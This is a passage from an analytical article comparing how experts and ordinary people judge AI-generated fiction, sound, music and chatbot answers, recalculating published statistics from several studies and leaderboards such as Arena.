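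The MFA readers also had more reason to take care. They earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality and $100 for ten on fidelity, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. As with the translators, the study can't fully separate the effects of training and effort.

The change between the rounds has more than one possible cause, because the first round used 50 authors and three models, while the second used 30 authors and only GPT-4o. In a comparison within each of the 30 authors, AI's share of quality choices rose after fine-tuning for 24 of them, with a median gain of 13.4 percentage points. But these figures pool all the readers, and most of the judgements came from the general public, so they are weak evidence of why the experts changed their minds.

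Fine-tuning also gave the models an advantage over the human writers. Each model had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 sample passages and whatever they had read before. This advantage matters most for fidelity. The writers were also not working in their own voices, and might have done better if they had chosen their own subject and style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the real authors' passages out of the comparison because readers might have recognized them or found them online.

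The excerpts tested voice and sentence-level style, which a longer work also needs, but they were too short to test plot, structure or character development. A reader from either group might enjoy 450 polished words and still lose patience with a whole novel written the same way.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's companion analysis gives different figures for how far the gap closed. On quality, a majority of the MFA readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of the first-round pairs, and a majority of the general readers did so in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, a majority of the MFA readers preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and a majority of the general readers did so in 68.9%, so the gap was only 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. On fidelity, the gap fell from 19.3 points to nearly zero.

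This comparison used the same experts and texts, so it isn't an independent replication. It had five general readers per pair and reduced each group's votes on a pair to a single majority verdict. With only 90 verdicts per group in the second round, it could easily have missed a real gap. Majority voting also distorts the size of a preference: in the first round, the MFA readers favored human writing in 73% of their individual choices but 83% of their majority verdicts. The main study counted every judgement and had about four times as many general readers. By its figures, the gap on quality fell from about 31 points to 12, which was still statistically significant.

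Chakrabarty and colleagues give general readers' preferences particular weight because those readers are closer to the people who buy books. Sales are a more direct test of the market, and the first results favor human writing. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a later study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies than books by people. Factors other than the prose, such as covers, marketing and the author's existing readership, could explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to treat a blind preference for a short excerpt as a forecast of sales.

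### Newer models and other readers

The study used models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated its comparison of MFA and general readers with newer models. Most later studies have asked only general readers, who usually like AI fiction at least as much as human fiction.

The largest of these tests is a New York Times quiz from March 2026, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-written passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite it in support of their results. However, the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) pointed out that an AI system had chosen the human passages before writing its own versions, and that some of its choices were not especially good. The passages were also short and isolated, and FlowingData (2026) expected longer ones to favour human writers, at least for now.

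For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults, each of whom read one of six complete short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People wrote three of the stories and AI wrote the other three. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality, as Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports, but they rated any story higher when told that a person wrote it. With only three stories of each kind, the result may depend heavily on which stories the researchers picked.

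In further experiments by Sears and Weisberg, people did no better than chance at guessing whether a story came from a person or a machine. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better than others, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This is consistent with the MFA results, because self-reported expertise is a much looser standard than a place on a competitive writing programme, and a reader can dislike a text without suspecting that a machine wrote it.

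Readers may even enjoy a quality they recognize as kitsch. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of preference ratings favoured the AI story over its human counterpart. The researchers also asked participants which story was kitschier and grouped them by what they took the word to mean. Those who associated kitsch with fluency found the AI story more enjoyable 80% of the time when they thought it was kitschier, and 52% of the time when they thought the human story was. Among those who equated kitsch with bad art, the corresponding figures were 29% and 91%.

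Newer models might appeal to more readers, but the evidence is thin. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared stories by different models. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o, which Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned, in 60% to 63% of votes, depending on how long GPT-5 reasoned before writing. But they slightly preferred DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers. Individual preferences varied widely, with one reader choosing the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 37%. A panel of three drawn from these seven could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on who was chosen.

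Poetry shows the same pattern among general readers. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, described in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), people without expertise in poetry correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or GPT-3.5 only 46.6% of the time. They also tended to rate the AI poems higher, although the human poets included Shakespeare. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers gave AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and human poems 4.18. They also tended to assume that a person had written the poems they liked, and participants who write poetry did this at least as much as everyone else. This finding concerns guesses about authorship, so it does not show whether poets also prefer AI poems.

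### A preference model for each reader

The studies so far treat each group as if it had one taste. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, started from individuals instead. They wanted to explain why some studies find that AI writes better stories than people and others find the opposite, and suspected that the readers, more than the texts, made the difference. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers:

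| Dataset | Texts | Human writers | AI writers | Readers | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLM | 122 film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to public film databases | BART-large, a small model | 68 business students | 7-point scales |
| HANNA | 1,056 stories | Average writers | 10 early models, such as GPT-2 | 10 crowd workers | 5-point scales |
| Confederacy | 65 stories from a single prompt | Writing students | 12 language models | 10 writing students | 10-point scales |
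| TTCW | 48 stories | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 14 yes/no questions |
| Pron vs Prompt | 180 film synopses of about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 critics | 7-point scales |

The business students in SLM favoured the AI text in 58% of comparisons, the students in Confederacy in 23%, the critics who read Pron in 13%, and the experts in TTCW in 2%.

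Marco and colleagues described every story by 17 features that software can measure, such as sentence length, vocabulary, how positive the mood is and how much it varies, and how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning. They then imagined each reader as adding these up with personal weights. The value, or utility, of story x to reader j is

U_j(x) = w_j1 × x_1 + w_j2 × x_2 + … + w_j17 × x_17,

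where x_1 to x_17 are the story's features and each w is the importance that the reader attaches to a feature.

Two readers can agree about what each story is like and still rank the stories in opposite orders, because they weight the features differently. For example, story A might score 0.8 for readability and 0.2 for variation in mood, and story B 0.3 and 0.9. A reader who gives readability a weight of 3 and variation in mood a weight of 1 values A at 2.6 and B at 1.8, and so prefers A. A reader with the reverse weights values A at 1.4 and B at 3.0, and so prefers B.

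The weights have to be estimated from the scores that readers gave, which Marco and colleagues did in four steps:

1. Add up each reader's scores for a story and rescale the totals so that the reader's lowest becomes 0 and highest becomes 1. This removes differences in strictness.
2. Pair up the stories that the reader scored differently, and record how the two differ on each of the 17 features.
3. For each reader, train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which story in a pair the reader preferred.
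4. Measure how much each feature helped the forest to separate preferred stories from rejected ones, and sort the readers into two clusters with similar results.

The formula therefore only illustrates the idea. Random forests can capture combinations of features that a weighted sum can't, and they predicted the readers' choices better than a linear method did.

The clusters largely matched the readers' backgrounds, although the software had no information about these. Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one cluster, and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. The writing students were split between the two.

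In the mainly lay cluster, the most useful features were sentence length, grammatical complexity, range of vocabulary and readability. These importance scores can show that sentence length mattered, but not whether the reader liked long or short sentences, so Marco and colleagues looked at the stories that each cluster favoured. In SLM, the preferred AI synopses had longer and more complex sentences than the human ones but scored as easier to read. This is possible because the readability measure, the SMOG index, counts words of three or more syllables and ignores grammatical complexity.

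In the mainly expert cluster, the important features included range of topics, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices, and mood. The experts favoured stories whose mood was more neutral on average but varied more from part to part. GPT-4's synopses in Pron vs Prompt were much more upbeat than Pron's, with an average mood score of 0.78 against 0.05, and their mood varied less than half as much. Neighbouring sentences in the favoured stories were also less similar, perhaps because critics enjoy less predictable transitions.

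The main weakness of the analysis is that the lay readers and the experts never read the same stories. The critics judged GPT-4 against an accomplished novelist, while the business students judged a small model against blurbs from film databases. Text lengths and scoring methods also differed. The two clusters could therefore reflect differences in the reading material as easily as differences between the readers. The overall share of votes for AI also depends on what each dataset contains. GPT-4 had the highest average scores in Confederacy and beat the human writers on most criteria, but the 23% figure is low because it also includes many weaker models.

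The materials can also affect the estimated weights. Suppose a critic prefers Pron's synopses only because the ideas are better. Since GPT-4's versions are also far more cheerful, the forest could predict this critic's choices well from mood alone, and mood would appear important even if the critic didn't care about it. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their results show associations, not causes, and that telling the two apart would require an experiment that changes one feature while holding the others constant.

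The split among the writing students is some evidence that the clusters reflect more than differences between the datasets, because all ten students scored stories written to the same prompt, on the same scales. But each read only 13 stories, too few to estimate 17 weights with any confidence. The experts also make up only 13 of the 101 readers, while 68 come from SLM.

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, both groups explained their choices between the same excerpts, which avoids the problem of different texts. Their explanations support the broad division, with general readers valuing ease of reading and trained writers valuing voice and the handling of character. They do not support the idea that lay readers enjoy long, complex sentences. That finding rests on the direction taken from SLM, where the AI synopses averaged 28 words per sentence and the human ones 25.

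## Generated sound: music-school raters and ordinary listeners

In several tests of generated sound, trained and untrained listeners scored the same clips on the same scales, whereas Marco and colleagues' lay and expert readers judged different stories. The most detailed of these sound tests, *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared ten text-to-audio systems, which turn a written description, such as "An aircraft motor is operating with rhythmic whirring, then wind roars", into a short recording.

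The expert panel consisted of three women from music schools. The public raters were ten people with bachelor's degrees and varied occupations. Three experts and three public raters scored each of 3,720 clips from 1 to 10 on five scales:

- **Quality:** how clear and free of distortion the sound is.
- **Complexity:** how many different sounds the clip contains and how they are layered.
- **Enjoyment:** how expressive, skilful and creative it is.
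- **Usefulness:** whether someone making a video or film could use it.
- **Match to the prompt:** whether the right sounds occur in the right order.

With only three people on the panel, each expert had to score every clip. A public rater scored about 1,100 on average.

### Working out one rank correlation

The main comparison used prompts about ordinary scenes such as kitchens, factories and train stations. These are the average scores for usefulness, with d² for the squared difference between a system's two ranks:

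| System | Public score | Expert score | Public rank | Expert rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tango 2 | 5.21 | 4.77 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tango | 5.20 | 4.45 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Auffusion | 4.94 | 4.57 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Make-An-Audio 2 | 4.55 | 3.90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Make-An-Audio | 4.46 | 3.89 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| AudioLDM | 3.94 | 3.14 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| AudioGen | 3.64 | 3.20 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
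| Stable Audio Open | 3.56 | 3.19 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| MAGNeT | 2.85 | 3.22 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so with ten systems

rho = 1 − (6 × 24) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 144/990 = 0.855.

The two groups ranked the systems very similarly and gave five of the ten the same rank. AudioLDM and MAGNeT, which swapped places near the bottom, account for three quarters of the sum of squared rank differences used to calculate Spearman's rho. But the experts' scores for the last four systems differ by only 0.08 points. Because rho uses only ranks, a move from seventh to tenth place counts as three ranks, however small the gap in scores.

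### Level and order on the other scales

The same calculation for the other scales gives the following results. Systems with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Scale | Public average | Expert average | Rho from the system averages | Rho as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.88 | 0.85 | 0.855 |
| Complexity | 3.51 | 2.91 | 0.74 | 0.758 |
| Enjoyment | 3.78 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 0.661 |
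| Quality | 5.24 | 5.61 | 0.63 | 0.588 |
| Match to the prompt | 5.24 | 6.53 | 0.49 | 0.358 |

On enjoyment, the experts' average score was almost a full point lower than the public's, but the two groups ranked the systems in a fairly similar order. On quality, their average scores were much closer, but their rankings differed more. The experts ranked AudioLDM 2 first for quality, while the public ranked it sixth and put Tango 2 first.

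Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the experts' and the public's average quality scores, and took this as a sign of general agreement about quality. But they used a paired t-test, which can only detect whether one group scored higher than the other on average. The public rated AudioLDM 2 and AudioLDM almost equally, at 5.29 and 5.25, while the experts gave them 6.84 and 3.44. The experts were therefore 1.55 points above the public on AudioLDM 2 and 1.81 points below on AudioLDM, and these differences largely cancel out in the average.

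The same two systems account for much of the disagreement about match to the prompt, where each moved five places, in opposite directions. Rho for the other eight systems alone would be 0.74 on match and 0.77 on quality. The public raters gave scores without comments, so it is unclear whether they missed a flaw in AudioLDM's clips or heard it and didn't mind.

The two groups also disagreed about the better systems, which the overall correlations don't show. On quality, enjoyment and usefulness, both groups ranked AudioLDM, AudioGen, Stable Audio Open and MAGNeT in the bottom four. Among the other six, rho is 0.83 for usefulness, but −0.06 for enjoyment and −0.38 for quality. Six systems are too few for a precise figure, but neither group's ranking of them on enjoyment or quality would have been much help in predicting the other's.

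The scores don't support the researchers' suggestion that experts value a close match to the prompt and penalize excessive complexity. A high match score shows that the experts thought the clips fitted their prompts, but not how much they cared about the fit. The complexity scale mostly measures how many sounds a clip contains, so a low score isn't a penalty. Estimating how much weight each group gives each quality would also require overall scores or preferences, which the raters didn't provide.

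### Errors in the published statistics

Some of the published correlations don't match the published averages. The correlation for usefulness is right, and those for enjoyment and complexity could be right if systems with the same rounded average had different unrounded ones. But the correlations for quality and match to the prompt can't be reproduced, however the ties are broken. The recalculated values are higher, so the paper overstates how much the two rankings differ on these two scales.

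The published t-value for usefulness, +3.835, also has the wrong sign. A positive value would mean that the experts gave higher scores than the public, but they gave lower ones. The t-value calculated from the averages is about −3.86.

The corrected correlations are still imprecise because they rest on ten systems. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.97 for usefulness and from −0.20 to 0.86 for match to the prompt. These intervals overlap so much that the groups may not agree more on one scale than on the other. Wang and colleagues report a significant correlation for enjoyment but not for quality. With ten systems, however, the threshold for significance is about 0.65, and the recalculated correlations are just above it for enjoyment (0.67) and just below it for quality (0.63).

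### Prompts for sounds that nobody has heard

A second test used prompts describing implausible sounds. The researchers combined everyday sound labels with rare or invented ones, such as "crystalline ice flute resonance", and had a language model turn each combination into an impossible scene.

Here the agreement between experts and public almost disappeared. The published averages give a rho of 0.25 for usefulness, 0.13 for quality and complexity, 0.09 for enjoyment and −0.09 for match to the prompt. The experts ranked Tango 2 first on quality, while the public ranked it eighth. The experts now ranked AudioLDM second, though they had ranked it last for quality on ordinary prompts. The paper concludes that Tango 2 outperformed the other systems in listeners' ratings, but it did so only in the experts' ratings.

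One possible reason is that listeners have no shared idea of what such a scene should sound like. Another is noise, since the public's average quality scores spanned less than one point, about half the range for ordinary prompts, so small errors could reorder the systems. Either way, the choice of prompts affected the agreement at least as much as the choice of scale did.

### Music training and everyday noises

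Musical training is only loosely related to most of this task. It may help someone notice distortion or an unnatural echo, but it doesn't teach them how a forklift should sound. Only ten of the 50 scenes behind the ordinary prompts were artistic or cultural, and those included a bookstore and a photography studio. Sound designers or film sound editors might have ranked the systems differently. Three raters are also too few to represent even music-school graduates, and because each scored every clip, one rater's unusual taste would affect all the expert averages.

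Both groups heard the same examples of good and bad clips for each scale and did a trial round. This makes the comparison fairer, but it probably also brought the groups' ratings closer together, since the public raters had learned what the researchers meant by quality. Unprepared listeners might disagree with experts more. The researchers also adjusted the scores of raters who strayed more than four points from the mean, which could have removed some real disagreement. Unequal effort is less of a problem than in the fiction study, where the trained readers earned far more, because here the experts received 2.25 yuan per clip and the public raters 1.85.

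*AudioEval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same university, supports the finding that the groups broadly agree about systems. It collected scores for 4,200 clips from 24 systems, including all ten in *TTA-Bench*. Three music graduates and three public raters from a pool of nine scored each clip. The groups' average scores for each system had correlations above 0.66 on all five scales (Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line). For single clips, whose scores are noisier, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.57.

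For match to the prompt, however, the experts gave higher scores than the public in *TTA-Bench* and lower scores in *AudioEval*. Both expert panels consisted of three women with a musical education, so musical training alone can't explain both results. Age could also account for some of the difference in *AudioEval*, where the experts were 39 to 43 years old and the public raters were 20 to 26.

*AudioEval* offers a hint that experts listen for finer details. An AI model trained to predict the scores made larger errors on the experts' quality scores than on the public's, and its errors on the experts' scores varied more with the type of sound. The researchers think the public relies on broad cues such as obvious noise, while experts apply different criteria to different sounds. But the errors are squared differences in points, so they would also be larger if the experts used more of the scale.

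### Musicians and other listeners judging music

Musical training is more obviously relevant when the output is music. In *MusicEval*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only experts (two conservatory teachers and twelve students) because they thought judging melody, harmony and rhythm often requires specialist knowledge. They also limited the prompts to pop and classical music, which most professional raters know better than hip-hop or metal. Because they had no public raters, their data can't show whether training affected the ratings.

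In a 2026 competition for music generators, volunteers rated ten-second instrumental clips from six finalists and from MusicGen-small, an existing model by Meta (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge*, 2026). The experts' scores and the scores from all listeners put the seven systems in the same order. This is weak evidence that experts and ordinary listeners agree, because 25 of the 35 responses came from experts, so the two sets of scores are largely based on the same ratings.

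It is possible to separate them. The published averages fit only one pair of totals, 160 ratings per system, of which 113 came from experts. Subtracting the experts' ratings leaves 47 per system from everyone else:

| System | Experts | Other listeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MusicGen-small | 3.42 | 3.81 |
| p05 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| e07 | 3.19 | 3.40 |
| e01 | 3.18 | 3.34 |
| e08 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| e05 | 2.93 | 3.06 |
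| p00 | 2.04 | 1.91 |

Only p05 and e07 change places, and rho is 0.96. The agreement is real, but "expert" was loosely defined to include anyone who had more than three years of musical background, worked in a music-related job, or rated their own music appreciation above 3. An enthusiastic listener with no training could therefore count as an expert.

*TASTE* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grouped listeners by years of musical training instead. Ten listeners had less than two years of training, and twelve had at least two years. Both groups rated piano pieces from four AI systems and a set of reference pieces. The trained listeners scored everything lower, by 0.20 to 0.44 points out of 5. Both groups put the reference pieces first and the same system second, but the system that untrained listeners ranked third came last with the trained ones. The rank correlation (rho) between the two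 groups was 0.70. The untrained listeners' scores for the bottom three systems were within 0.07 points of each other, so the difference in rankings may not reflect a real difference in taste.

Trained listeners gave stricter scores than untrained listeners but were no better at identifying the scene or mood the music was meant to evoke. After rating a clip, listeners chose which of two descriptions belonged to it. Untrained listeners chose correctly 66.7% of the time and trained listeners 66.1%.

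Amateurs can be stricter than trained listeners. In *MuSpike* (2025), a test of music from spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons, amateurs scored the AI pieces lower than the expert groups did. The amateurs' average scores for these pieces on the four main questions were between 1.33 and 1.62. They gave human compositions about 3.6 on two of the same questions, without being told which pieces were human.

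The sharpest contrast between scales comes from music editing. Boudaghi and Zare (2025), in *MusRec*, had professional musicians and ordinary listeners rate seven systems that change the instrument or genre of an existing recording. The listeners gave one score for sound quality and another for the transfer itself. The published averages give these values of rho:

| Task | Sound quality | Transfer |
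| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the instrument | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Changing the genre | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The musicians and the ordinary listeners ranked the systems consistently on sound quality, but their rankings had almost nothing in common on whether a piece had taken on the new genre. Boudaghi and Zare nevertheless describe the relative ranking as consistent across the two groups. On genre, the musicians put AudioLDM2 first, while the ordinary listeners had it tied for fifth with another system. Musicians may have a more exact idea of what defines a genre. But noise could also have produced this result, because the genre-transfer scores were close together and the averages appear to come from only 11 musicians and 10 other listeners, who each gave one score per system.

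## Chatbot leaderboards: public votes and specialist checks

The listeners in these studies rated clips that researchers had chosen, whereas voters on a chatbot leaderboard ask their own questions. The leaderboard votes are therefore closer to everyday use, but two groups of voters may differ in what they ask as well as in how they judge the answers.

### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS, the research group that first ran the site, filtered out conversations that named a model or company, since the names might have revealed which model was answering. The site also paired models of similar strength more often, because they are the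 hardest to rank against each other.

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Arena. On 22 November 2026, it ranked 427 text models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. With a lead that small, voters would be expected to prefer Carbon to Argon in 51% of comparisons.

Some of these votes come from people who didn't set out to compare models. In March 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through, and in May it started counting the results. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding, so the change affected what the leaderboard measures as well as the number of votes. Arena also found that the new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models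 from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

### Experts who re-judge public votes

The most direct way to check public votes is to see whether experts agree with them when shown the same answers. LMSYS did this for Arena's 2024 paper, using randomly chosen comparisons from the site. One set of 160 compared OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model from Meta. A second set, apparently of the same size, compared GPT-4-Turbo with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who looked up the facts in each answer. They can't have been specialists in everything Arena's users ask about, so the audit mainly tests whether public votes agree with the judgments of careful fact-checkers.

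| Share of battles with the same verdict | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Public and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

LMSYS reported that experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 points more often than they agreed with the public, and attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no single right answer. But the gap was over 14 points in battles against Llama and only about one point in battles against GPT-3.5, where expert 2 agreed with the public more often than with expert 1.

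The percentages also overstate agreement, because everyone usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Against Llama, the public chose it 81% of the time and expert 1 chose it 89%. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree on about 75% of battles, slightly more than the 72.8% in the table. Excluding ties, kappa between the public and an expert ranges from −0.07 to 0.42. Between the two experts, it is 0.51 for the Llama battles and 0.16 for the others. These estimates are rough because they depend on how LMSYS counted ties, but they suggest that a single public vote is weak evidence of what a careful judge would say.

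A ranking depends on averages, and here the groups were much closer. Both clearly preferred GPT-4-Turbo, the experts by a wider margin:

| Share choosing GPT-4-Turbo | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

In rating points, the public's votes put the leading model about 250 ahead of Llama and 200 ahead of GPT-3.5, while the experts' average win rates put it about 350 and 315 ahead. Voters who miss errors at random would shrink the leads in this way, because people who guess split their votes evenly and pull every win rate towards 50%, but they wouldn't change the order of the models. The order changes only if some models benefit more than others from the errors that voters miss. We can't learn much about whether this happens from an audit in which one model is far ahead of both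 opponents.

Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, ran a better test of the ranking order, using Arena's votes on models that answer questions about images. They sampled five English-language battles for each pair of models and had four PhD students choose the answer they preferred, producing 516 labelled battles. A Bradley–Terry ranking from the students' verdicts matched the public ranking with a rho of 0.87. The released battles cover 17 models, which gives rho a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.95. Each model appeared in only about 60 of the labelled battles, so noise in the students' ranking could account for some of the remaining difference between the two rankings.

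Three of the students also judged the same 100 battles. Excluding ties, they agreed with the original voters 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 56% and 59%. The gap may be small because the students and the public had similar backgrounds and did similar tasks. Chou and colleagues think most of the site's users work in scientific or technical fields. They also asked the students for a preference, whereas LMSYS asked for careful fact-checking. Specialists judging answers in their own field could still produce a different ranking.

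### Surge AI's objection

Surge AI was much harsher, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it analysed. In one example, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge argues that visitors skim for a couple of seconds, don't check facts, and reward length, bold text and emojis.

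Surge does not explain who judged the votes, how it chose them, whether they knew which answer had won, or how often they agreed with one another. It also does not explain how it counted ties, which makes the 52% almost impossible to interpret. If every verdict had to pick a winner, random votes would disagree with Surge half the time, so Arena's votes would be no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation in VisionArena. If Surge counted a tie against a win as a disagreement, the figure is less surprising, because by that count VisionArena's users and PhD students disagreed 44% of the time, and the students disagreed with one another 41% of the time.

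Surge also sells expert annotation, so it has a commercial reason to criticize free public votes. Arena has a commercial interest in defending them because it sells AI companies rankings and analytics based on those votes, as Asplund describes in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model provides better support for Surge's complaint. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of the model on the leaderboard. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the site's statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site then tightened its rules. In an interview that Willison also quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been fairly easy to tune a version of the model to reach the top, and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

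A company can't exploit random mistakes by tuning a model for votes. If tuning raises the model's rank, voters must share some preferences that other models don't satisfy as well. We don't know whether experts would also have ranked the tuned version higher, since nobody seems to have shown them both versions.

### Arena Expert selects prompts

Arena also has a leaderboard called Arena Expert, which selects prompts rather than voters. It uses only the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and show the most depth of reasoning, and the voters are still the members of the public who wrote them. An earlier category for difficult prompts, Arena Hard, includes about a third of all prompts. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced Arena Expert in November 2025, before the site was renamed Arena.

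The choice of prompts can make a large difference. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models in December 2025. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1, were almost level in the general ranking but far apart in the expert one:

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
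| Opus's lead | −5 | 105 |
| Predicted share of comparisons that Opus wins | 49.3% | 64.7% |

Opus went from winning about half of its comparisons with Grok to winning almost two in three. LMArena calls the difference between a model's two scores its "expert advantage", which was +85 for Opus and −25 for Grok. Only the 110-point gap between these figures is meaningful, because it measures how far the models moved relative to each other.

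Models that reason before answering generally did better on the expert prompts, with a median advantage of +15 points, compared with −9 for the rest. Between two models with equal general scores, this 24-point difference would give the reasoning model about 53% of the wins on expert prompts. Individual models varied far more. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points when it answered immediately but only 52 when it reasoned first, and Google's small Gemma models lost 48 on average.

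LMArena describes the expert prompts as coming from "expert users" and interprets the scores as experts' preferences. But it selects the prompts by their content, and nobody checks the voters' qualifications. Someone who can write a detailed question about tax law probably knows more about tax than the average visitor, but a student could paste in a difficult exam question without being able to judge the answers. The task and the raters both change between the two rankings, so the scores can't show which change moved Opus and Grok apart.

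The task alone can have a large effect on results. In an analysis for the 2024 paper, LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on recommending films. The AI model GPT-4-Turbo judged every comparison, so a change of rater can't explain the difference. Results also vary by task on the current site, where Arena ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on creative writing prompts, although it was eighth overall in November 2026.

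Researchers could separate the two explanations by having specialists re-judge battles from both lists. If the specialists agreed with the original voters on the expert prompts, task difficulty would probably explain most of the gap between the lists. Researchers could also compare how the same voters judge the two kinds of prompt.

Opus has since overtaken Grok in the general ranking. In November 2026, Arena had Opus 4.5 in 54th place and Grok 4.1 in 69th. A five-point gap can easily reverse as votes accumulate. Opus, which had done well on expert prompts, may also have benefited from the harder prompts that Arena began to include in May.

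### Sorting by subject or by profession

Along with Arena Expert, LMArena introduced eight occupational leaderboards, including ones for law, medicine and mathematics. These also sort prompts by subject, regardless of the voter's occupation. In November 2026, the software leaderboard used 3.1 million votes, a third of the overall total, and Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point.

Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data-labelling company Scale AI, would rank models for different regions, professions and age groups, using unpaid votes from people in more than 100 countries. To analyse 108,176 prompts from Showdown comparisons, Scale Labs took each user's most recent job title from their résumé and had a language model assign it to one of 12 professional categories.

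Grouping votes by profession gives more information about the voters than Arena's categories do, but it doesn't show whether they are experts on the question they asked. An accountant who asks about a rash, for example, votes as a layperson. Scale Labs also found that different professions use chatbots for different purposes, so a difference between lawyers' and engineers' rankings could come from their prompts as much as from their standards. Limiting a leaderboard to specialists who ask about their own field, as MedArena does with clinicians, excludes votes on subjects outside the voter's expertise. Other people would still have to judge the same answers before anyone could tell what the specialists' training contributes.

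### Correcting for length and formatting

LMArena had applied "style control" to the scores in its December 2025 comparison. This correction addresses the complaint that voters reward long, heavily formatted answers. Chou and colleagues explain how it works on the image questions. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ_1 × z_1 + … + γ_k × z_k))).

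Each z is the rescaled difference between the two answers in a feature such as length or number of headings, and is positive when A has more. Each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The fitting program estimates the strengths (θ) and the style effects (γ) together from the same votes, and the leaderboard uses only the strengths.

For the image questions, length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.27. The number of specific names in an answer came next at 0.13, while bold text had a γ of only 0.05 and lists and headings were close to zero. The table shows what the figures for length mean when two equally strong models give answers that differ by one unit on the rescaled length measure:

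| Type of image question | γ for length | Predicted wins for the longer answer | Equivalent lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 0.27 | 57% | 47 |
| Describing a picture | 0.46 | 61% | 80 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 59% | 63 |
| Coding | 0.20 | 55% | 35 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 55% | 33 |

Without style control, a model whose answers were always longer by this amount would appear about 47 points better than an equally strong rival. That is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard, where the first 15 models are now within 34 points of one another. Chou and colleagues found that InternVL2, then the highest-rated open model for images, held that position largely because of its style.

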